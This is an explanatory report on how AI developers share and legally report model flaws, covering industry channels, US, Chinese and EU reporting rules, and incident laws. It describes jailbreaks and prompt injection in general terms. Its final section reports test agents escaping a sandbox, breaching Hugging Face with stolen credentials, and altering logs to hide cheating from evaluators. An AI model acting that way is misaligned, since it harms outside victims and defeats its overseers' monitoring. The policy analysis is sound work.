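Suppose a developer discovers a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and suspects that a competitor's model has the same weakness. If it sends the full prompt, the competitor can measure how often the prompt works and train against it. If it sends only a classifier, the competitor can block similar prompts and look for past misuse, but cannot tell whether its own model would have answered. With only a warning, the competitor would have to guess at the details, though it might have reason to monitor questions about biology more closely. The developer never needs to send its model's answers, which are the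 most dangerous text, because a competitor that has the prompt can run it with its own test questions.

A developer can also combine the options by sending a warning without the prompt to every company that might be affected, then sending the prompt only to those that reply with a named security contact. This would limit the number of copies of the prompt, but each exchange of messages takes time, which matters if criminals are already using the jailbreak.

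### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main private channel for AI flaws belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that has also proposed a jailbreak rating system. Its six members in mid-2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that members may share:

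- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they may test their own models against a shared jailbreak, improve their filters, or generate training data to close a known safety gap. These limits matter because the members are competitors, and a report on what an unreleased model can do in biology could reveal a good deal about a rival's progress. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply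 with competition law, but it has not explained how anyone would detect a member using the information for other purposes.

Members have used the channel to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026. The Forum also drew on the agreement to develop test data for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of reports, how long they took to arrive or an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public figures on how much members use the channel. Such totals would reveal nothing about individual jailbreaks, so the need for secrecy is a poor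 reason to withhold them.

The Forum's membership also limits who receives details. Of the eight companies whose services CERT/CC named in its 2025 jailbreak advisory, three (DeepSeek, Mistral and X) were not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and is exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

The agreement could partly make up for the NDAs in the biology bounties. Anthropic could share a jailbreak through the Forum even when the researcher who found it is not allowed to warn OpenAI directly, though the researcher would have no way of knowing whether Anthropic had done so.

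### US government channels

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader body to share AI security information, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would establish it with the government's AI testers at CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive's report on the plan. An ISAC collects threat reports from companies in one industry and distributes them to its members. Banks and hospitals have had such centres for years.

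In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the AI-ISAC as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The centre does not appear to have launched since, so it has no members, no rules on what they may share and no record of sharing. If it opens, it could reach the hospitals and power companies that use AI models, unlike the Forum's agreement.

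CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, describes how companies that develop, supply or use AI systems can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency. It includes checklists of what to report and explains how CISA may pass the information to other partners. Senders can mark their reports with Traffic Light Protocol labels to limit who sees them. CISA does not appear to have published figures on how many companies have used the playbook.

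CISA's role in AI policy is also uncertain. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that the task force President Trump announced in October does not include the agency. Experts told Geller that this could make it harder for the task force to work with critical infrastructure operators.

AI developers also share information with government testers through separate voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order asked developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The order also called for a classified process to measure the models' cyber abilities. The testers get access to the model itself, so they can look for flaws the developer has missed and don't have to rely on the developer's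 description of known flaws.

Little is publicly known about how much developers tell these testers or what agencies may do with the information. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clearer rules on when agencies might have to make voluntarily supplied information public. The suspension of Fable 5 gives developers another reason to fix a flaw before briefing the government.

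Meserole argues that policymakers should improve existing channels instead of creating new ones, because it is faster to build on trusted relationships. That is sensible for the Forum's members, who have such relationships, but less helpful to a small developer or a hospital outside these channels.

### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that tells others about a flaw may worry that the information will be used in a lawsuit. Its main protection in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (not to be confused with the agency CISA). The Act shields companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

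The Act that provides this protection expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only through temporary funding laws. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

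Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants to add a provision that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act for ten years.

The uncertainty has not stopped companies from sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing or were planning to share more. AI developers are more likely than established security companies to be in that position.

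Even if Congress renews the Act, it may not cover every AI flaw. The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities and ways of defeating security controls. It defines those controls as measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system. EchoLeak clearly qualifies because it exposed private data. A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a pathogen may not, because it need not damage or expose any system. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to update them. One addition would be distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model to copy its abilities.

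Other federal protection has shrunk. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a council, ANCHOR-CI, where companies and officials can discuss threats to critical infrastructure. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the council's charter omits the liability protections that members of its predecessor had. In November, the White House task force discussed how to encourage companies to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, but it has announced no new protection.

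### Competition law

Competition law matters more for sharing between AI developers than for MAPP, because AI developers would be sharing with direct rivals. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is unlikely to harm customers, but the risk is greater if the companies also agree on how to respond. If three developers found that the same feature made their models easy to jailbreak, they might all want to switch it off for a month. Customers could see that as a safety measure or as an agreement not to compete.

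Meserole asked for guidance on what security information companies may exchange under competition and export-control law. Legis1 reports that Meserole also told the hearing that competition law had prevented even basic industry discussions about how to counter distillation. The Forum's members do exchange jailbreaks, but their lawyers evidently consider some subjects riskier than others.

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June 2026, would exempt companies from competition law when they exchange information in good faith about certain serious AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's release if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. Price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal. According to the AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and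 Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) page, a group of House members introduced a separate bill in July on how competition law applies to sharing information about AI risks. Neither proposal is law.

Latta's amendment would fill part of the gap in the 2015 Act. It covers AI that could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, so developers could share the pathogen jailbreak. It would not normally cover a leak like EchoLeak, but the Act already covers those. The amendment would protect developers only from competition law, not from other lawsuits.

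A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and used the information almost entirely for security, and it would need internal controls to prevent other uses. The security purpose could be difficult to prove for a jailbreak, because training a model on a competitor's examples makes it both safer and more attractive as a product. The Forum's list of permitted uses, backed by records of who received each report and what they did with it, would help a member show that it qualifies.

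## Mandatory vulnerability reporting in China and the European Union

A Chinese law that took effect on 1 September 2021 requires companies to tell the government about a vulnerability in their products within two days, whether or not a fix exists. This law led Microsoft to treat some of its partners differently. The European Union began requiring reports on 11 September 2026. The first report is due within 24 hours, but only once attackers are exploiting the vulnerability. Under either law, officials whom neither the reporter nor the developer chose can learn of a vulnerability during the embargo.

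### China's two-day rule

China's internet regulator, its police ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the rules together in July 2021. According to Duan and Xie, of the law firm Han Kun, the internet regulator coordinates supervision, while MIIT has overall responsibility for product vulnerabilities.

Article 7 sets out the main duties, which fall on companies that provide network products (hardware or software). A provider that discovers or hears of a vulnerability must verify it and assess the damage it could do. If another company's component is the cause, the provider must alert that company. Within two days, the provider must also send MIIT's vulnerability-sharing platform the product's name, model and version, along with the vulnerability's technical characteristics, danger and reach. It must arrange a fix and tell customers who need to act.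 Article 7 sets no severity threshold for reporting, although The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021) describes this as a duty to report critical flaws.

Article 6 of China's regulations, quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only "encourages" outside researchers to report vulnerabilities, and to the product's provider rather than the government. Press accounts also overstated this provision; ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* reported that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. The difference is small in practice because the provider then has two days to tell MIIT.

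Article 9 restricts what finders may publish:

- They must wait until the provider has a fix. To publish earlier, they must consult the provider and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which assess the case first.
- They must publish the fix or other protective measures at the same time as the vulnerability.
- They may not publish tools made for exploiting vulnerabilities, or details of vulnerabilities in systems that network operators are using.
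- During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish.
- They may not give undisclosed vulnerability information to organisations or individuals abroad, other than the product's provider.

In coordinated disclosure, researchers ordinarily wait for a fix before publishing. If the provider ignores their report, many Western policies let them publish after 90 days, but China sets no date after which they may do so.

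Researchers can still report a vulnerability to a foreign company if it is in that company's own product, as Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) points out, but the ban on telling foreign parties prevents them from reporting it to foreign coordinators. A researcher in Shanghai who found a prompt injection that works on eight companies' agents could write to each company about its own agent, but sending the unpublished details to CERT/CC, directly or through FLARE-AI, would appear to break the rule.

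Information under a foreign embargo can also flow into China. CERT/CC told DeepSeek about two jailbreaks on 6 March 2025, 50 days before publication. If MIIT counts jailbreaks as product vulnerabilities, DeepSeek had until 8 March to report them. A report that day would have given the ministry 48 days' notice of techniques that also worked on American companies' models. DeepSeek denied that the problem was an architectural vulnerability, and there is no public sign that it filed a report.

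### Where Chinese reports go

Under Article 7, MIIT's platform passes each report at once to CNCERT, China's national incident-response team, and to a national centre for security notifications linked to the police ministry. CNCERT has no connection with CERT/CC in the United States.

In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso used public Chinese documents to find out where CNCERT sends vulnerability information. They found that its technical partners receive it, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, as well as a university and a security company with past links to military hacking. The ministry could therefore receive details of a flaw before the software's developer has had time to write a patch.

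They show who has access, but they do not trace any particular report from a company's form to an attack. A state security office may also have defensive reasons to read such reports. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* said that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days (vulnerabilities with no patch available) probably reflected the first full year of the rules. The timing fits, but those groups could also have bought more exploits or become better at finding them. Together, the two reports are good evidence that the system allows offensive use, but weaker evidence that it led to any particular attack.

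China gives defensive reasons for the rules. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarises the provider's duties as getting vulnerabilities patched and published promptly and helping users to protect themselves. Article 4 also forbids any organisation or individual to exploit vulnerabilities in ways that endanger network security. That would cover a criminal, but it probably would not restrain an intelligence agency acting on other legal authority. The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* argues that the rules leave room for opportunistic offensive use but were not written only for that, which seems the most plausible reading. Before 2021 many Chinese companies had no formal way to receive vulnerability reports, and Article 5 now requires them to keep a channel open and retain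 its logs for at least six months.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4Shell

The best-known dispute under the new system concerned Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a Java logging component. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the component, on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December. MIIT said it had learned of the vulnerability that day, from other organisations.

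Later that month, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its threat-sharing platform for six months because the company had not reported the bug promptly. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised its severity. If the company had told the ministry within two days, officials would have known about one of the most dangerous vulnerabilities in years by 26 November, 13 days before the public.

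It is unclear which rule Alibaba Cloud broke. Apache provided the component, so Alibaba Cloud was an outside finder, and it notified the provider, as Article 6 encourages. MIIT may have reasoned that Alibaba Cloud also had to report because its own products contained the component, or it may have been enforcing the terms of the partnership. Alibaba Cloud lost its partner status and was not fined, which fits the second explanation. The episode gave Chinese security teams a reason to report vulnerabilities to the ministry early, even those in other people's software.

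### What triggers a report in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Article 14 places the reporting duty on the "manufacturer", which for software is normally the developer.

Under the Act, a developer must report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, exclude vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. The EU duty is therefore far narrower than China's. In the research described earlier, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities. At that rate, a company that learned of 1,000 vulnerabilities in its products would have to report about 13 in the EU and all 1,000 in China.

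EchoLeak would not have met Article 14's test, despite its severity score of 9.3, because Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it. But only Microsoft was able to check. A developer that keeps few logs, or rarely reads them, will seldom become aware of exploitation and so will seldom have to report it. Article 14 therefore places the heaviest reporting burden on the companies that monitor their products best. This weakness could be worse for AI agents than for other software, because hidden instructions are easy to miss in ordinary logs.

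Once a developer does become aware, it must send three reports:

| Report | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | The exploited vulnerability and, where known, the EU countries where the product is available |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | General information about the product, vulnerability and exploit; measures the developer has taken and users can take; how sensitive the information is |
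| Final report | 14 days after a mitigation or remediation is available | Severity and impact, any information about the attacker, and details of the fix |

Suppose the developer of a coding agent that runs on users' computers learns at 9 am on Monday 7 December that criminals are hiding instructions in shared code to make the agent send them passwords. The developer must send the early warning by 9 am on Tuesday and the full notification by 9 am on Thursday. If it releases a fix on 21 December, it has until 4 January to send the final report. Article 14 sets no deadline for the fix, so a flaw that nobody can fix might never lead to a final report. The national authority can ask for interim updates.

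The developer must also tell affected users, and all users where appropriate, about the vulnerability and what they can do about it. If it doesn't do so in good time, the authorities may tell users themselves. This departs significantly from the usual embargo. Early notice could be very useful in the case of the coding agent, since users could stop opening unfamiliar code. Article 14 sets no deadline in hours for this notice and no procedure for postponing it, so the developer must judge how much to say while the attack still works.

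Companies must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security. The recitals give the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a company uses for its updates. Tampering with a model's weights before customers download them would be much the same. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

### From one national team to the rest of Europe

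Developers file reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) at the same time. The CSIRT must then forward it without delay to its counterparts in every other EU country where the product is available. A report on software sold across the EU therefore reaches 27 national teams and ENISA. The teams must also give their countries' market regulators the information they need to enforce the Act.

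The first recipient is normally the team in the EU country where the company mainly takes its security decisions. If the company takes those decisions outside the EU, as an American AI developer may, it reports in the EU country where it has the most employees. A company with no establishment in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, its importer, and then its distributor. If it has none of the three, it reports in the country where most of its EU users live.

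The platform can also take voluntary reports from anyone, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. A researcher could use it to report a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, though CSIRTs may deal with mandatory reports first. If an outsider reports a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, the CSIRT must tell the developer.

A CSIRT can delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions. The risk of forwarding must outweigh the benefit, and handling restrictions such as the Traffic Light Protocol must be unable to reduce that risk enough. At least one of four further conditions must also hold:

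- The developer expects an effective mitigation within 72 hours. If it does not arrive in time, the CSIRT must forward the report.
- The report contains enough to create an exploit, particularly one that people with little skill could use. The delay ends when an effective mitigation is available.
- The CSIRT can send the other teams enough partial information for them to protect people. It must send the rest once there is a mitigation.
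- The CSIRT learned of the vulnerability while acting as the intermediary in a coordinated disclosure. It may then wait until the parties consent and the delay is no longer strictly necessary.

A CSIRT may also withhold reports from a counterpart that cannot keep them confidential, or stop using the platform if an attacker has compromised it. Each time it delays a report, it must immediately tell ENISA the reason for the delay and when it intends to forward the report.

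The second condition fits prompt injection well. If the coding-agent report quotes the criminals' hidden text, anyone who reads it can reuse the attack. The first CSIRT could withhold the wording and warn the others only that criminals are using instructions hidden in shared code to steal passwords.

It is harder to decide when the delay ends for AI. The European Commission lists security updates and advice to users as examples of an effective mitigation, but does not say how effective a mitigation must be. Suppose the developer cuts the attack's success rate from 60 per cent to 4 per cent. If that counts as effective, the CSIRT must now send the full report to as many as 26 other teams, although the attack text still sometimes works and may work far more often on a competitor's agent.

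Withholding details from ENISA is harder. The CSIRT can do so only for the 72-hour notification, and only if the developer indicates that the exploitation is confined to one country, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would itself create an imminent high risk. ENISA still learns the product, the general nature of the exploit and the fact that details are missing. If ENISA suspects a risk to the whole market, it must recommend that the CSIRT release the full notification, but it cannot order this.

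A developer may ask for any of these delays but cannot impose one, and it cannot keep the report from the first CSIRT. Article 16 refers to the sensitivity rating in the developer's early warning, but under Article 14 the developer provides that rating only with the 72-hour notification. This mismatch may rarely matter because early warnings contain so little.

### The 2023 open letter and the final text

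On 3 October 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act, more than 50 security experts published the *Joint Letter of Experts on CRA and Vulnerability Disclosure*. The signatories included people from Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They objected to giving governments details of vulnerabilities before a fix existed.

They made three main arguments. Dozens of agencies would have access to a running list of unpatched vulnerabilities, and attackers would try to steal it. Governments could use the list themselves for intelligence or surveillance, which the draft did nothing to prohibit. Finally, officials' early involvement could disrupt the work of researchers and developers, and make researchers less willing to report. The experts wanted the duty removed or rewritten, and they got little of the rewriting they proposed:

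| The experts' request | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Require a report only after a mitigation is public, within 72 hours | First report still due 24 hours after learning of exploitation |
| Forbid agencies to use reports for intelligence, surveillance or offence | No such ban in the reporting provisions |
| Leave out vulnerabilities exploited only in good-faith research | Adopted |

The negotiators added other protections. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, reports would have gone first to ENISA, which could hold them back on loosely defined security grounds. The final text gives that decision to the national CSIRTs, under the conditions set out above. ENISA and the CSIRTs may share unfixed vulnerabilities only with those who need to know, and ENISA must report any breach of the platform. Filing a report does not by itself increase a company's liability.

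These changes partly address the fear of theft, as does Article 14's requirement for general information rather than exploit code. A thief would often learn that a product has a problem without learning how to exploit it. But the Commission accepts in the delegated regulation that a notification could, in rare cases, be enough to build an attack without further research. Reports that quote a jailbreak or a prompt injection could easily be among those cases.

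The surveillance objection remains largely unanswered. Need-to-know is a weak restriction, because an intelligence service can argue that it needs to know about any vulnerability attackers are using. National laws may add other limits. In the United States, by contrast, CISA forbids federal agencies to pass the reports they receive to the process that decides whether to keep vulnerabilities secret. The EU could have adopted a similar rule without delaying reports.

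The EU requires reports only of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, which makes the reports less useful for spying. A vulnerability is most valuable to an intelligence service when nobody else knows about it. By the time a European team hears of one, at least one attacker knows about it and the developer is working on a fix, so it may not stay useful for long. China's platform receives vulnerabilities that are still secret and may stay unpatched for months. The two systems differ more in what they collect than in any explicit limits on spying.

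The Act's recitals direct regulators assessing a product's risks to consider whether the laws of the supplier's home country allow arbitrary access to company data or impose intelligence duties without independent oversight. The passage names no country, but China's reporting rule is an obvious candidate for this scrutiny.

Chinese developers who sell in Europe could face conflicting duties under the two laws. If attackers exploit an unpatched flaw in such a developer's product, Article 14 requires the developer to tell a European CSIRT within 24 hours. China's rule bars finders from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. It is unclear whether this ban applies to a provider reporting on its own product. If it does, the early warning might be vague enough to comply, but the more detailed notification due within 72 hours would be more likely to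 breach the ban.

### Disclosure policies from December 2027

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, including Article 13, which requires developers to have a coordinated disclosure policy. The recitals describe coordinated disclosure as a structured process that lets the developer diagnose and remedy a vulnerability before anyone gives the details to third parties or the public. Researchers should also be able to report anonymously through a CSIRT. Developers can choose whether to offer bug bounties.

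Developers will also need a single point of contact that is not limited to automated tools, so an AI company could not make its chatbot the only way to report a problem with that chatbot.

Developers must start reporting exploited vulnerabilities to governments 15 months before they must provide an address where outsiders can report vulnerabilities to them. More than a third of the 264 AI companies in the Edinburgh study had no channel for such outside reports. Such a company could easily miss a researcher's warning of an ongoing attack, and the 24-hour reporting period would not start until someone there became aware of the attack.

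Article 13 will also require developers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. AI developers often replace their models much sooner. They will be allowed to fix only the latest version if users of earlier versions can upgrade for free and without extra costs to adapt their hardware and software. The hospital that had retrained a downloaded model on referral letters would struggle to switch without such costs, so its supplier might have to keep fixing the old version.

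Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty, by contrast, applies to products already on the market and continues after support ends, although companies don't have to search their old products for problems. The developer of an abandoned agent would therefore have to report an attack it heard about, even if it no longer had to fix the flaw.

### The first months of EU reporting

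The platform was operating by 14 September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The German government published a first assessment on 1 December. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the assessment found that the reporting processes work, but that there are problems with testing bodies and capacity. The testing bodies matter for the product requirements that start in 2027, not for vulnerability reports.

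Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published a count of reports, so it is too early to say whether companies are complying or how often CSIRTs delay forwarding them. ENISA has until September 2028 to produce its first report on trends in the notifications. A monthly count of all reports and of delayed ones would be available much sooner and would not reveal anything about individual flaws.

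Enforcement is also limited for now. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 14, but the provisions on fines do not apply until December 2027. Even then, small companies will face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source software stewards, such as foundations that support a project over the long term, will face no fines at all.

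### Which AI products the laws cover

The EU's duty applies to a "product with digital elements", which is commercially supplied hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. The term also covers remote processing if the developer is responsible for the processing software and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of a mobile app that needs the developer's own online service, which is how chatbot apps work.

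The Act does not cover cloud services that are not part of such a product. Article 14 generally does not apply to a model offered only through a website or a programming interface, even if thousands of businesses depend on it. A separate EU directive, NIS 2, requires larger cloud providers to report significant incidents, but not exploited vulnerabilities as such. The EU's AI Act has its own duties for serious incidents.

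According to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*, China's rules instead distinguish product suppliers from network operators, which include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides network services. A company that offers its AI model only online is therefore at least an operator, and must verify and fix vulnerabilities in its systems. The duty to report vulnerabilities within two days applies to product providers, and it is uncertain whether a hosted model also counts as a product.

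| AI product | EU exploited-vulnerability report | China's two-day report |
|---|---|---|
| App that relies on the developer's own hosted model | Covers the app and the hosted processing it needs | Covers the app; unclear for the hosted model |
| Model available only through a website or programming interface | Generally not covered | Unclear |
| Downloadable model that the developer sells | Probably covered | Probably covered |
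| Free downloadable model that the developer does not monetise | Generally not covered, though a steward may have to report | Probably covered |
| Device with a built-in model | Covered, except under some sector laws | Covered |

The Chinese column assumes that the provider operates in China. In the EU column, downloadable models are in doubt because the Act defines software as consisting of "computer code", and it is debatable whether a file of numerical weights is code. Developers usually supply weights with software to run them, which would bring at least that software within the Act. The sector exceptions include medical devices and motor vehicles, so the manufacturer of an AI system that qualifies as a medical device has no duty under Article 14 for that system.

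The distinction between apps and websites can create different reporting duties even when users face the same danger. Suppose a developer offers a hosted model through both a phone app and a website, while a competitor offers only a website. If criminals exploit the same prompt injection in both companies' models, the first company has to report it and the second probably does not.

Responsibility also splits when one company builds an app on another's model. The hosted model counts as part of the app only if its developer built it under the app maker's responsibility, which is unlikely for a general-purpose model. The app maker would have to report an exploited flaw in its own product, but the model's developer, which is best able to repair the model, might have no duty to tell anyone in the EU. The EU rules would not cover a benefits chatbot like the earlier example if a European agency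 built it solely for its own use, because the agency would not be supplying it on the market.

It is harder to say whether a jailbreak counts. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines cyber threats to include harm to people as well as to systems. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to plan an attack is arguably exploiting the developer's system without permission. But the recitals describe a security breach that affects users or other people, and in many jailbreaks nobody's security has been breached when the model answers. Article 14 clearly covers a prompt injection that steals a user's passwords, but it may not cover a jailbreak that yields instructions for making a pathogen, even though officials would probably want to hear about the jailbreak sooner. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* refers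 companies with questions about scope to the Commission's guidance of July 2026.

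## AI incident-reporting laws and the Hugging Face breach

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. These laws mostly require a report when a model has caused serious harm, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires one when attackers are exploiting a weakness in a product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Lawyers still disagree about whether any of these laws required OpenAI to report the breach.

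### Who learned of the breach, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, the models, running as agents, compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

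OpenAI gives the later dates in its technical report. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert led its staff to the hacking test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved, and announced this on 21 July.

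OpenAI told the victim the same day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Most of the delay came before it made the connection, so a legal deadline that runs from discovery would have done little to shorten it.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It could report the bug through the routine process of coordinated disclosure, but had no equivalent process for telling a regulator that its own agents had exploited one.

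The agents later used a different Artifactory vulnerability. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described Artifactory only by its function and said it was working with the vendor on a patch. It named the program a week later. OpenAI also began notifying other services where agents had used exposed credentials, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement.

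OpenAI brought in outsiders to check its findings. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its account of what the agents did inside the two companies' networks. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, assessed the models' behaviour and were to publish their findings along with the terms of their engagement. As OpenAI described it, their task did not cover the company's own decisions, such as resuming the tests on 7 July. OpenAI is reviewing its own response procedures. No incident-reporting law gave METR a right to more access, so OpenAI could decide what to offer.

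### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will set a 72-hour deadline at the start of 2027.

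All three laws define a reportable incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. Two of these cover theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third covers catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach fits none of the three because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

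The fourth category requires no injury, but it sets three conditions that must all be met:

- **The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. OpenAI has since reported that models in the runs it reviewed sometimes tried to erase or alter logs so that an evaluator would not notice their cheating. This makes the condition easier to meet, although a court might not regard the grading of a test as "controls or monitoring".
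- **The deception happens "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the words. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, and did not set out to see whether models would deceive it or attack a real company.
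- **The incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".** California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which describes the breach well. But the risk must be of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the actual damage was nowhere near that. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy.

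The breach arguably meets the first two conditions but may well fail the third, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have advised that no report was due. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

If California's deadline had applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. By then, OpenAI had already published more than a state report requires. Arnold and Llerena describe the required content as little more than the date and a brief summary. A legal duty would make more difference with a company that prefers to stay quiet. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only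 when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

| Outcome in the Act | The Hugging Face breach |
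|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | No |
| "Serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | Very unlikely, since Hugging Face contained the attack within days |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible if the agents took personal data, but OpenAI reports only limited internal data and four private code repositories |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Only if copied code and compromised servers count as seriously harmed property |

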